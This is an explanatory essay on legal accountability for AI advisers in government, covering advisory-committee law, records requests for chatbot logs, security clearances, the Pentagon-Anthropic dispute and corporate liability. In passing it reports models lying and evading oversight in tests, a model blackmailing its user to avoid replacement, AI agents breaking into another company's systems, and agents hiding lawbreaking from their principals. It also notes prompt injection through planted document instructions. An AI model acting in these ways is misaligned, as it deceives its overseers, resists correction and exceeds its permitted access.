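The AI procurement system took much longer than the appointment. The economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a notice from the government's media agency, MIA. In a later speech, published in MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new system was ready to begin. He has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

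Rama's own figures suggest Albania did not need an AI minister to make tenders more competitive. He said the share of procurements negotiated directly, without a competition, had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year, before the new system existed.

Under the new plan, people will make the final decisions, so an identifiable official remains responsible for each award. But Diella is to oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. A specification can determine who wins a tender before any bid arrives, for example by requiring a feature that only one company offers. Whoever controls Diella's instructions could therefore favour a bidder without bribing anyone, and the official who signs the contract might see nothing wrong.

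## Do the open-government rules on advisory committees cover an AI?

A slanted tender specification is easier to catch if the public can read the advice behind it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) gives Americans a chance to read such advice when people outside government advise the executive branch as a group. Most of the Act's duties fall on the agency seeking the advice, not on the adviser, so a court could in principle apply it to an AI's advice without treating the AI as a legal person. But the Act covers committees, which have members, and this makes it harder to apply to an AI.

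### What the Act requires

*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) traces the Act to a 1970 House report, which found that advisory committees had multiplied and that agencies ran them inconsistently and without enough openness. Congress worried about both waste and who was giving the advice. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the Justice Department had issued guidelines as early as 1950 because it feared these committees would bring industry leaders together with official approval and make it easier for them to restrain competition. Agencies reported 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year.

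A committee under the Act cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter that states its purpose, its cost and the official it reports to. Its members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The agency normally has to announce each meeting at least seven days ahead and open it to the public, unless one of a fixed list of exemptions justifies closing it. A federal official attends each meeting and can adjourn it. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and anyone can see its papers without filing a freedom-of-information request, though the agency may withhold some of them. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

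The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, reissued its detailed rule on them in December 2025. eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) requires agencies to have procedures to ensure that a committee's recommendations come from its independent judgment, without inappropriate influence from a special interest or the official who appointed its members.

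Violating the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not carry a prison sentence. People who want a committee's papers can sue the government, and a judge can order it to comply. When two campaign groups sued over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the trial court dismissed the claims against the outsiders who had allegedly taken part. So even for human advisers, the Act's main consequence is a loss of privacy.

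### Which groups count

The definition of an advisory committee covers any committee, board, panel, task force "or other similar group" that a statute, the President or an agency establishes, or that the President or an agency "utilizes", to get advice. The exemptions are wide. Advice that an official seeks from one person, or from several people who each give their own view, is exempt. So are groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, bodies that mainly carry out decisions and, usually, subcommittees that report only to a parent committee.

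The Supreme Court narrowed the definition further in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Since 1952 the department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association to rate possible judges in confidence. A legal foundation sued for the names, minutes and reports. The department plainly made use of the committee, but the Court held that it did not "utilize" the committee in the sense Congress meant. Justice William Brennan wrote that the word, read literally, would cover "any group of two or more persons" whose advice the government sought, so a President who asked a civil rights organisation for its views on nominees would need a charter and minutes. Brennan limited the word to groups that the government had formed, or that quasi-public bodies had formed for it. He called the question close, and chose this reading partly to avoid deciding whether the Act interfered with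 the President's power to nominate judges.

The opinion also quotes a congressional report explaining that the Act does not apply to people or organisations that have contracts with federal agencies. An AI developer that sells an agency a licence has such a contract, so the sale does not make the developer an advisory committee.

### Votes and vetoes

The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons (AAPS) sued over President Clinton's task force on health care. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (1993), held that the task force was exempt from the open-government rules, because the court treated Hillary Clinton, who chaired it, as in effect a federal official. But private consultants had worked with the task force's working group, and the court sent that part of the case back for more evidence. It held that a consultant could count as a member if his role was "functionally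 indistinguishable from those of the other members". Lawyers call such a person a *de facto* member.

In January 2001 President George W. Bush created a group to develop energy policy and named only federal officials to it. In the Cheney litigation, Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club invoked the *de facto* doctrine, alleging that energy executives had taken part so fully that they had become members. Judge Raymond Randolph, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's 2003 ruling in *In re Cheney*, objected that the AAPS court had cited no section of the Act to support the doctrine. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back and suggested that the appeals court might reconsider the doctrine.

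Randolph then wrote the unanimous opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Cheney* (2005). He held that a presidential committee is wholly federal if the President has given only federal officials a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. He compared an influential outsider to an aide who accompanies a senator to a committee hearing. The aide "might exert great influence", but nobody would call him a member of the committee.

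Suppose an outside consultant prepares the options for a group like Cheney's. She leaves out a carbon tax, writes up three other policies, estimates their costs and drafts the final report. The officials then vote for one of the three. She has probably shaped the result more than any official, but she is not a member, because only officials voted. An AI that did the same work would fall outside the test for the same reason.

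Randolph's rule is easy to apply and protects the privacy of the President's consultations. To measure an outsider's influence, a court would have to examine those consultations, which the government was resisting. His comparison of outsiders with aides is weaker, because an aide works for the official he advises and can lose his job, while an energy executive works for an energy company. FindLaw's *The Decision Dismissing the Lawsuit Against Vice President Dick Cheney* lists at least six troubling aspects of the ruling, starting with its tension with Supreme Court cases. It points out that Kenneth Lay, who ran the energy company Enron, might have attended the meetings without triggering the Act.

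Randolph based the strict test on the President's need for confidential advice. A challenger could argue that the 1993 test should still apply to an ordinary agency's committee, where that need is weaker.

### One official and one chatbot

None of these three cases involved software, so applying them to AI is a matter of analysis and not of settled law.

The Act almost certainly does not cover an official who consults ChatGPT one-on-one, however often she does so and however closely she follows its answers. It applies to groups, and GSA's rule excludes meetings with an individual. The Act would not cover daily phone calls to a retired professor either, so the AI creates no accountability gap here.

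The professor advises one official, but thousands of officials can consult the same model, so a slant in it could affect more decisions than most committees do. FACA still would not apply, because its coverage does not depend on how much influence an adviser has.

### A committee that drafts with AI

The Act would already cover a committee of twelve outside pesticide experts whose chair had an AI write the first draft of its report. The AI would not be a member, because GSA's rule defines a member as "an individual who serves by appointment or invitation". The nearest category is staff, which includes any "private individual, or other party" who supports the committee. That might describe the AI's operator, but it hardly fits the software.

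The duty to make records public would matter most. It covers working papers, drafts and studies prepared for or by the committee, and a draft that the AI wrote and the chair circulated fits that wording easily. The minutes must also include copies of reports and other materials that the committee received at the meeting. It is less certain that the chair's prompts are covered, though they look like working papers if she typed them to produce the committee's report. If another member asked a chatbot about a toxicology study and told nobody, it would be hard to show that the exchange was prepared for the committee.

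The provision on independent judgment could also apply. An agency that supplied the AI and wrote its standing instructions could steer the committee's report through the draft. GSA usually lets subcommittees meet in private, but not when the parent committee will adopt their advice without further deliberation. Similarly, a committee that approves an AI's draft unchanged leaves the public very little deliberation to watch. The balance requirement would help less because it concerns the members, and twelve people with opposing views could satisfy it while all starting from the same draft.

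An agency can avoid these duties by appointing only officials to a committee and letting them use the AI. GSA's rule may encourage this. Before an agency sets up a committee at its own discretion, it must explain why it cannot get the advice from a cheaper and less burdensome source, and an AI subscription is an obvious candidate. For example, three civil servants could meet in private and ask a model the questions that the agency once put to twelve scientists in public.

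The outcome is less clear if the officials give the AI a vote. A committee of four officials and a voting AI does not look "composed wholly" of federal employees, as the exemption requires. But if only an individual can be a member, all four members are federal employees and the committee stays exempt. A court could avoid that odd result by attributing the AI's vote to whoever controls its instructions. If that were an outside contractor, the committee would lose its exemption.

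### A panel of AI agents

Suppose an agency sets up five AI agents to advise on electricity prices. It tells them to argue as an economist, an engineer, a power company, a trade union and a consumer group, and to agree on a recommendation. This looks much more like an advisory committee, because the agency established the panel and wants its collective advice. The court in the 1993 case looked for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and the panel arguably has all three. The statutory definition includes the word "panel" and does not mention people.

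The rest of the Act, however, is written for committees of people. GSA's definition of a member does not settle the question, because government lawyers concluded in a 1994 opinion, which the housing finance regulator FHFA has published, that courts should not look to GSA's rules for a definitive reading of FACA. But Brennan also wrote of "persons". The exemption for federal groups gives a rather absurd result here, because a panel with no human members contains nobody from outside the government. A judge would probably not reach the exemption, and would see the panel as one official running a program five times.

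That is probably the right reading of the present Act. A challenger could reply that Congress wanted to expose biased proposals, which a panel of AI agents can also produce. But in *Public Citizen* the Court relied on the Act's purpose to narrow its wording, and using that purpose to extend the Act to software would be a bolder step.

The panel of AI agents creates an accountability gap, because five human outsiders doing the same job as a group would need a charter, public notice and open meetings. If a court did apply the Act to the panel, the requirement for balanced membership would be the hardest to meet. The agent that argues for the trade union doesn't represent any union, and the agency wrote its instructions. If all five agents run on one model, they may also overlook the same things. An agency that disliked the first recommendation could rewrite the instructions and rerun the panel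 until it got one it preferred.

Openness would be easier with AI agents than with people. The agents' whole debate is text, so the agency could publish it along with the instructions they were given and any earlier runs. Giving seven days' notice would be pointless, though, for a meeting that lasts two minutes.

### Prompts as government records

When FACA does not apply, the public has to rely on records law. The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request the records they hold. This right is weaker than the one FACA gives, because it works only after the event and agencies can often withhold drafts and recommendations made before a decision. FACA's rules for closing a committee's meeting contain no such exception for deliberation, as the ABA complained in *Public Citizen*.

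The National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Under the guidance, prompts are probably records if someone saves them in an agency system and either circulates them or uses them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Answers are probably records if someone saves them there and uses them for official business. Text that stays only in an employee's ChatGPT or Claude account is not necessarily a record. In one example, an employee who asks an AI some early questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses the answers, probably has no records to keep.

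That example is easy because the answers affected nothing. Suppose instead that she follows the chatbot's recommendation and saves only her own memo. The National Archives lists being relied on in decision-making as a sign that something is a record, which suggests that she should have kept the exchange. But each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, and an official may have reason not to save an exchange she doesn't want on record.

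An agency may not keep even a proper record for long. It can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A prompt that produced a draft could count as intermediary. The agency can also destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, once it no longer needs it. The U.S. Army (2025) had already set a stricter rule, telling the owners of its AI systems to capture the records those systems generate, expressly including users' prompts.

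Under UK law, the first question is whether a public body holds the information. In May 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, published guidance titled *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Under the guidance, if staff use AI for work, people can request both the prompts and the output. If the tool keeps old conversations, the public body must search it when a request covers them. A public body cannot refuse to release an AI's answer just because it is wrong, but should tell the requester about any doubts about its accuracy.

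### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT logs

The best-known release came before that guidance. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said in an interview that he often had conversations with ChatGPT. Someone then asked his department, DSIT, for his full history. DSIT refused in February, explaining in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the export mixed personal and official chats, and that separating them would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It accepted that it held the official chats, though the request had raised the possibility that the account was Kyle's own. It also suggested wording for a narrower request that it could answer.

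A request in those words arrived the same day, and the department released the official prompts and responses on 11 March. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. Chris Stokel-Walker, the journalist who obtained the logs, wrote in New Scientist that the release was a world first and set a legal precedent. It was a precedent only in a loose sense, because a department made the decision and no court or tribunal had ruled on it. Under the American guidance, the same chats might not have been records unless Kyle had saved or used them.

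Three days after the release, someone asked for the official AI conversations of four other ministers in the department. This time the department said it held relevant information but rejected the request as vexatious. DSIT (2025) argued that checking the material would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on its resources. Its explanation describes a large volume of data unrelated to "Peter Kyle MP's ChatGPT history", which was not part of the request, and reads as if an official had copied it from another refusal. According to New Scientist, a request in April established that one of the four, the AI minister Feryal Clark, had not used ChatGPT in her official role. Stokel-Walker also asked for the department's internal messages about his story, and the department rejected that request as vexatious too.

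Other requests have failed because there was nothing to release. When someone asked the Home Office about its use of ChatGPT, it answered that it held no information, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepted this in December 2025 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025). Thousands of civil servants have used Redbox, a chatbot built for the government, but departments say they do not keep the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the firm, was surprised that the government could not retrieve them. The ICO now advises public bodies to move official material from AI tools into their own filing systems and decide how long to keep it.

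## Can an AI adviser hold a security clearance, or lose one?

Governments screen the people who give them their most sensitive advice because the public can't inspect that advice. In the United States, someone who advises on weapons, spying or war plans usually needs a security clearance, the government's permission to see its secrets. No AI system has a clearance or could get one, yet the US military already runs AI models on its classified networks.

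### How a clearance binds a person

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three conditions for seeing classified information. An agency must find the person eligible, the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a *need to know* the particular information for official work. An expert on North Korean missiles may hold a top-secret clearance and still have no right to read about American spies in Moscow.

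Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about foreign relatives, debts, drug use and arrests, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then applies thirteen guidelines. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process*, the adjudicator considers all reliable information about the person, favourable and unfavourable, under the "whole-person concept".

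Vetting continues after someone receives a clearance. Automated checks of criminal and financial records have largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years, and clearance holders must report foreign travel and similar events. If something worrying turns up, the agency can revoke the clearance. The holder gets written reasons and can appeal within the executive branch, but losing a clearance often means losing the job.

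The most famous adviser to lose a security clearance was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission revoked his clearance in 1954, citing his communist associations and defects in his character, though he had also made powerful enemies by opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The decision ended his career as a government adviser. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

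The nondisclosure agreement still binds people after they leave the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the government review he had agreed to. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court held that he had breached a fiduciary obligation, so the rule that disloyal advisers can't keep their profits also applies to intelligence officers. People who deliberately leak defence secrets can also go to prison for up to ten years on each count.

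Courts rarely question the decision to refuse a clearance, though they can hear some constitutional claims. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, part of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The Court said that no one has a right to a clearance, and that the decision is a prediction about future behaviour that outsiders are badly placed to make.

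### The thirteen guidelines applied to a model

The guidelines are about people's lives, but some of the concerns behind them also apply to software.

| Guidelines | Concern about a person | Nearest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference | Loyalty to another state, or relatives whom it could threaten | Foreign control of the developer, or foreign tampering with the training data |
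| Financial considerations | Debts that make bribes tempting | None |
| Sexual behaviour, alcohol, drugs | Blackmail and poor self-control | None |
| Psychological conditions | Impaired judgement or reliability | Erratic or invented answers |
| Personal conduct, criminal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking | Deceiving users or testers |
| Handling protected information, use of information technology | Carelessness with secrets, or misuse of computers | The same behaviour |
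| Outside activities | Work for someone with conflicting interests | Other customers of the same model |

Adjudicators care about debts mainly because they give outsiders a hold over the debtor. A model has no debts, but outsiders can influence it in other ways, such as by hiding instructions in a document it will read. Checking only for unpaid loans would miss this, so the guideline on debts would need new content, though its purpose still makes sense.

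Foreign ties can also be a concern with an AI adviser, but mostly through its developer. The Chinese government might put pressure on an analyst whose brother lives in Shanghai. It might do the same to an engineer who helped train an American model and has family in China.

The model may even be safer than a human adviser when it comes to outside activities. A human consultant takes what she learns from one client to the next, but a copy of a model on an isolated network can't pass information to the copies that serve other customers.

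The guideline on personal conduct is the easiest to apply to an AI system. It treats lying during the vetting process as especially serious, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models lied deliberately and tried to evade human oversight, though it cautions that models may not behave this way outside such tests. A human applicant who lied to investigators would probably be refused a clearance, and the refusal would stay on their record. If a model lied, its developer could retrain it and submit it again, and the adjudicator would have to decide whether it was the same applicant. The whole-person concept would not settle that question, because it assumes one person with one past.

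Clearances also depend on conscience. The Department of Energy's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* states that "no coercive policing could replace the self-discipline and integrity" of the person who holds the secrets. Judging whether a model has anything like integrity is much harder than judging a person's, but an agency can police a model much more easily because it can log everything the model does.

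Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, say that even for people, many standard vetting practices rest on limited evidence that they work. They note that testers can quickly run a huge number of automated checks on a model, which nobody can do with a job applicant.

### What an AI system goes through instead

Obama's order separately requires agencies to keep unauthorised people out of "automated information systems" that handle classified information, and to protect the information inside. A model on a classified network comes under this rule, so the law treats it as a system that holds secrets rather than as an official with access to them.

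Before an agency switches on such a system, its staff work out how sensitive the data will be, install the required safeguards and have an assessor test them. A senior *authorising official* then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This official is the named person who answers for the decision to use the system, though not for each piece of advice it produces.

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by *impact level*. Level 5 covers its most sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers information classified as secret. People commonly use "level 7" for systems that hold more highly classified material. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI models now run at levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users. Staff can build AI agents there and may run them on level 5 data.

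The supplier of an AI system goes through a process closer to personal vetting. A company that handles classified information under a government contract needs a *facility clearance*, which the government can revoke. Its senior managers and the employees who work with the classified information need personal clearances. The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. A company with a foreign parent may have to hand control of its classified work to a board of cleared Americans whom the parent cannot direct.

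All these checks are meant to protect secrets and keep out intruders. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise intelligence reports, and the model tends to play down evidence against what its user already believes. The model could still pass every check if the network is secure, the engineers have clearances and no foreign investor controls the developer.

Clearance vetting might not catch a human analyst with the same habit, because it does not test expertise. But an adjudicator at least assesses a person's honesty and vulnerability to pressure, and the authorisation of a computer system includes no equivalent. Other officials may test the model's accuracy before the agency buys it.

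The need-to-know rule is also harder to apply to a model. Suppose a model that can search reports on both submarines and satellites quotes a line from a submarine report to an officer cleared only to work on satellites. The executive order requires somebody in the government to decide that each recipient needs the information, and in this case nobody did. A human assistant who passed on the line would have broken the rules, but when a model does it, the fault lies with whoever set its permissions.

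### Who counts as an insider

Agencies also run programmes to catch *insiders*, people who use their legitimate access to do harm. Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduce the official definitions to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, networks or other important assets, and takes actions that can damage national security, deliberately or not.

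A model on a classified network can meet both conditions. But most of the rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so an agency's programme may not cover the model at all. The only problem is whom the rules can bind. The definitions already include people who do harm by accident, so nobody has to settle whether a model can intend anything.

British definitions have the same limit. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier version of their article, gives two definitions from the UK's official authority on personnel security. The old one covered a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. The one adopted in 2023 covers any person who has or used to have authorised access or knowledge, which makes every employee an insider. Martin and Mercer's own definition is "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful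 ways", and they say it works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

Personnel security experts judge trustworthiness by a person's intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Martin and Mercer think the last three translate reasonably well to AI, but that benign intentions apply less clearly. Most known human insiders became harmful after joining their organisation, and a model can also change after an organisation starts using it, because of new data, edited instructions or tampering. An AI insider would usually have access to far more information than a human one, since organisations use AI because it can process so much.

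One of their views seems to have changed within months. In the March 2025 version, they saw no obvious AI counterpart to an employee who turns hostile just before leaving. The October article omits that claim and cites a test they call contrived, in which a model blackmailed its user to avoid being replaced.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That may be fair about the damage, since a leaked war plan is equally useful to an enemy whoever leaked it. It is less convincing about the law, because fear of prison may deter a human insider from leaking, and if it doesn't, prosecutors can charge her. The agency can cut off a model's access in seconds, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, but it can't do anything more to the model.

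Calling the model an insider would therefore subject it to the agency's monitoring without making anyone accountable for a leak. The Espionage Act does apply to an official who loses defence information through gross negligence, which might include connecting an untested model to the internet. But if the officials had been reasonably careful, no one would be accountable for the leak, even though a person who sent the same file on purpose could go to prison.

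### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has far more power over a model's supplier, and it used that power against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in military operations since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

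The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that covers all its products and affiliates, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

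Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic's challenges went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim.

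That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk as the possibility that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the definition requires no bad motive, and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant subversion by deception, and objected that the majority's reading covers a contractor that openly enforces its contract.

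The government's best argument is that a commander cannot plan around a tool that might refuse to work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

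This is a good reason to buy from somebody else, and agencies can usually end a contract without accusing the supplier of anything. The label also cost Anthropic business with other contractors, so it needs a stronger justification than a disagreement over terms. The majority accepted the risk to military operations as that justification and gave the Pentagon extra deference on national security, much as the Supreme Court did in *Egan*.

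The dispute began over a contract, not over advice that Claude had given or secrets it had leaked. The model's behaviour did come up at the hearing, where Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Other large language models are also hard to predict, yet Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added two of them to GenAI.mil in August. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

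On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring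 (2026) expects agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

The memorandum also directs agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology, which may include sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet staff. Other provisions order tests of whether AI systems are reliable and controllable. These tests come closer than network security does to checking a model's judgement, but failing them gives the agency a reason not to use the model and does not cost the model a clearance.

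Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for the lawful use of AI and for protecting civil liberties. This fits the principle that responsibility should follow control, because the memorandum takes control away from the developer once the government depends on a system. The developer's loss of control could also delay repairs. A developer that discovers its model is giving dangerous advice would need the government's approval before making a material change, and until then the officials using the model would have to decide whether to keep relying on it.

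## What is lost when the penalty falls on a company and not on the adviser?

An agency can stop using a model it finds unreliable, but neither the agency nor a court can punish the model. Any penalty for an AI's advice falls on a person or a company, usually the operator or the developer. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the penalty, which may be to compensate the victim, deter other wrongdoers, stop a bad adviser from advising others, or express public blame.

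Suppose a US federal pension board hires a consulting firm, the contractor, to help it choose investments. The contractor supplies an AI adviser built on another company's model. An investment fund pays that company, the developer, $50,000 whenever the model's advice leads a board to buy the fund. The developer's sales staff agreed to the fee. Its engineers trained the model partly on how much revenue the model's answers brought in, but didn't know which funds paid. The contractor didn't know about the fee or the training. The model recommends the fund. The board buys it and ends up $400,000 worse off than if it had bought a cheaper one.

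This case is invented, but a human consultant who secretly took the same fee would be a familiar kind of cheat.

### Compensation, exclusion and blame

If the board only wants its money back, a company is usually a better defendant than a person. A consultant may not have $400,000, but a large developer or contractor probably does. This is less true of small operators. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that whoever stands behind an AI agent may be dead, abroad, hard to find or unable to pay.

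A regulator that bars the consultant from practice protects the next pension board she would have advised, even if she could easily pay a fine. Apart from small trials such as Utah's, regulators have no similar power over a general-purpose model, though a court might. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026).

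An order withdrawing a popular AI model would take it away from the millions of people it serves well, so judges will probably hesitate to issue one over one kind of bad advice. Striking off a doctor is much less disruptive, because the patients can usually find another. An exclusion is also harder to make last for a model. A barred consultant is still the same person when she changes firms, but a developer can release a new model under a new name, and somebody then has to decide whether the old order covers it.

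Public blame is the hardest purpose to achieve through a company. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Newsday reports that his office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and that OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting. Even if Uthmeier is right about the conversations, prosecutors could not convict OpenAI without also showing that the company itself had committed a crime.

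Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that a lawsuit is a poor substitute for prosecution. Damages "only move money between two parties", while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct. A court can also order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision. A civil claim requires a victim who is willing to sue. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but a prosecutor would not have had the same commercial reason to drop the matter.

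Slabe argues that convicting a company also affects the people behind it, because shareholders lose money and officers' careers suffer. But it affects them unevenly. A shareholder who had never heard of the pension board would pay part of the fine, while the sales manager who agreed the fee might already have left with her bonus.

In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that temples, companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. The pension case involves many identifiable people, but none of them did what the crooked consultant did.

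### Who meant to deceive the board?

Fraud, bribery and wilful breaches of duty require a guilty state of mind, while negligence does not. The human consultant knew that the fund was paying her and hid it from the board, so a prosecutor could charge her with fraud. At the developer, the sales staff knew about the fee but not how it affected the advice, and the engineers knew about the training but not the fee. The model produced the slanted recommendation, but it cannot be a defendant, whatever its internal state.

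American law usually holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit as part of their jobs and for its benefit. But corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, which gives the example of a small firm whose AI agent trades securities while its human traders are away. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis concluded from this that, unless the law adapts, companies will become harder to hold liable as they move work from employees to algorithms, as described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*.

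Petrin finds the same dependence on human fault in British and Canadian law. In both, a company is directly liable only for the wrongs of people senior enough to count as its directing mind, and vicariously liable for those of more junior staff. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew or intended, a doctrine called *collective scienter*. If a court did this in the pension case, it would treat the developer as knowing about both the fee and the training on revenue. But if no one had checked whether the model favoured the fund, no employee would know whether it did, and the court could not attribute that knowledge to the developer.

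A company therefore has a reason not to check. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that an AI agent built only to serve its principal might even hide its lawbreaking from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think existing criminal law can deal with some of this evasion. They would look for recklessness in the decision to release the system, not at the moment of harm. They also rely on the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. In their experiments, AI agents kept pursuing a goal through repeated failures, and negotiating agents used deception that nobody had asked for. As evidence like this accumulates, developers will find it harder to claim they did not know what their systems might do.

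That argument would work against a developer that had seen signs of bias and cancelled the test that would have confirmed it. It is weaker in the pension case, where each department did its own job. Gervais and Nay themselves want criminal law to remain a backstop, because stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage its credibility.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should stop looking for intentions in AI programs. They compare these programs to agents that create risks for other people but lack human intentions, and they hold that the responsible parties are always the people and companies that build and use them. If liability depended on what an AI intended, its users could escape rules that would apply if they had employed a person.

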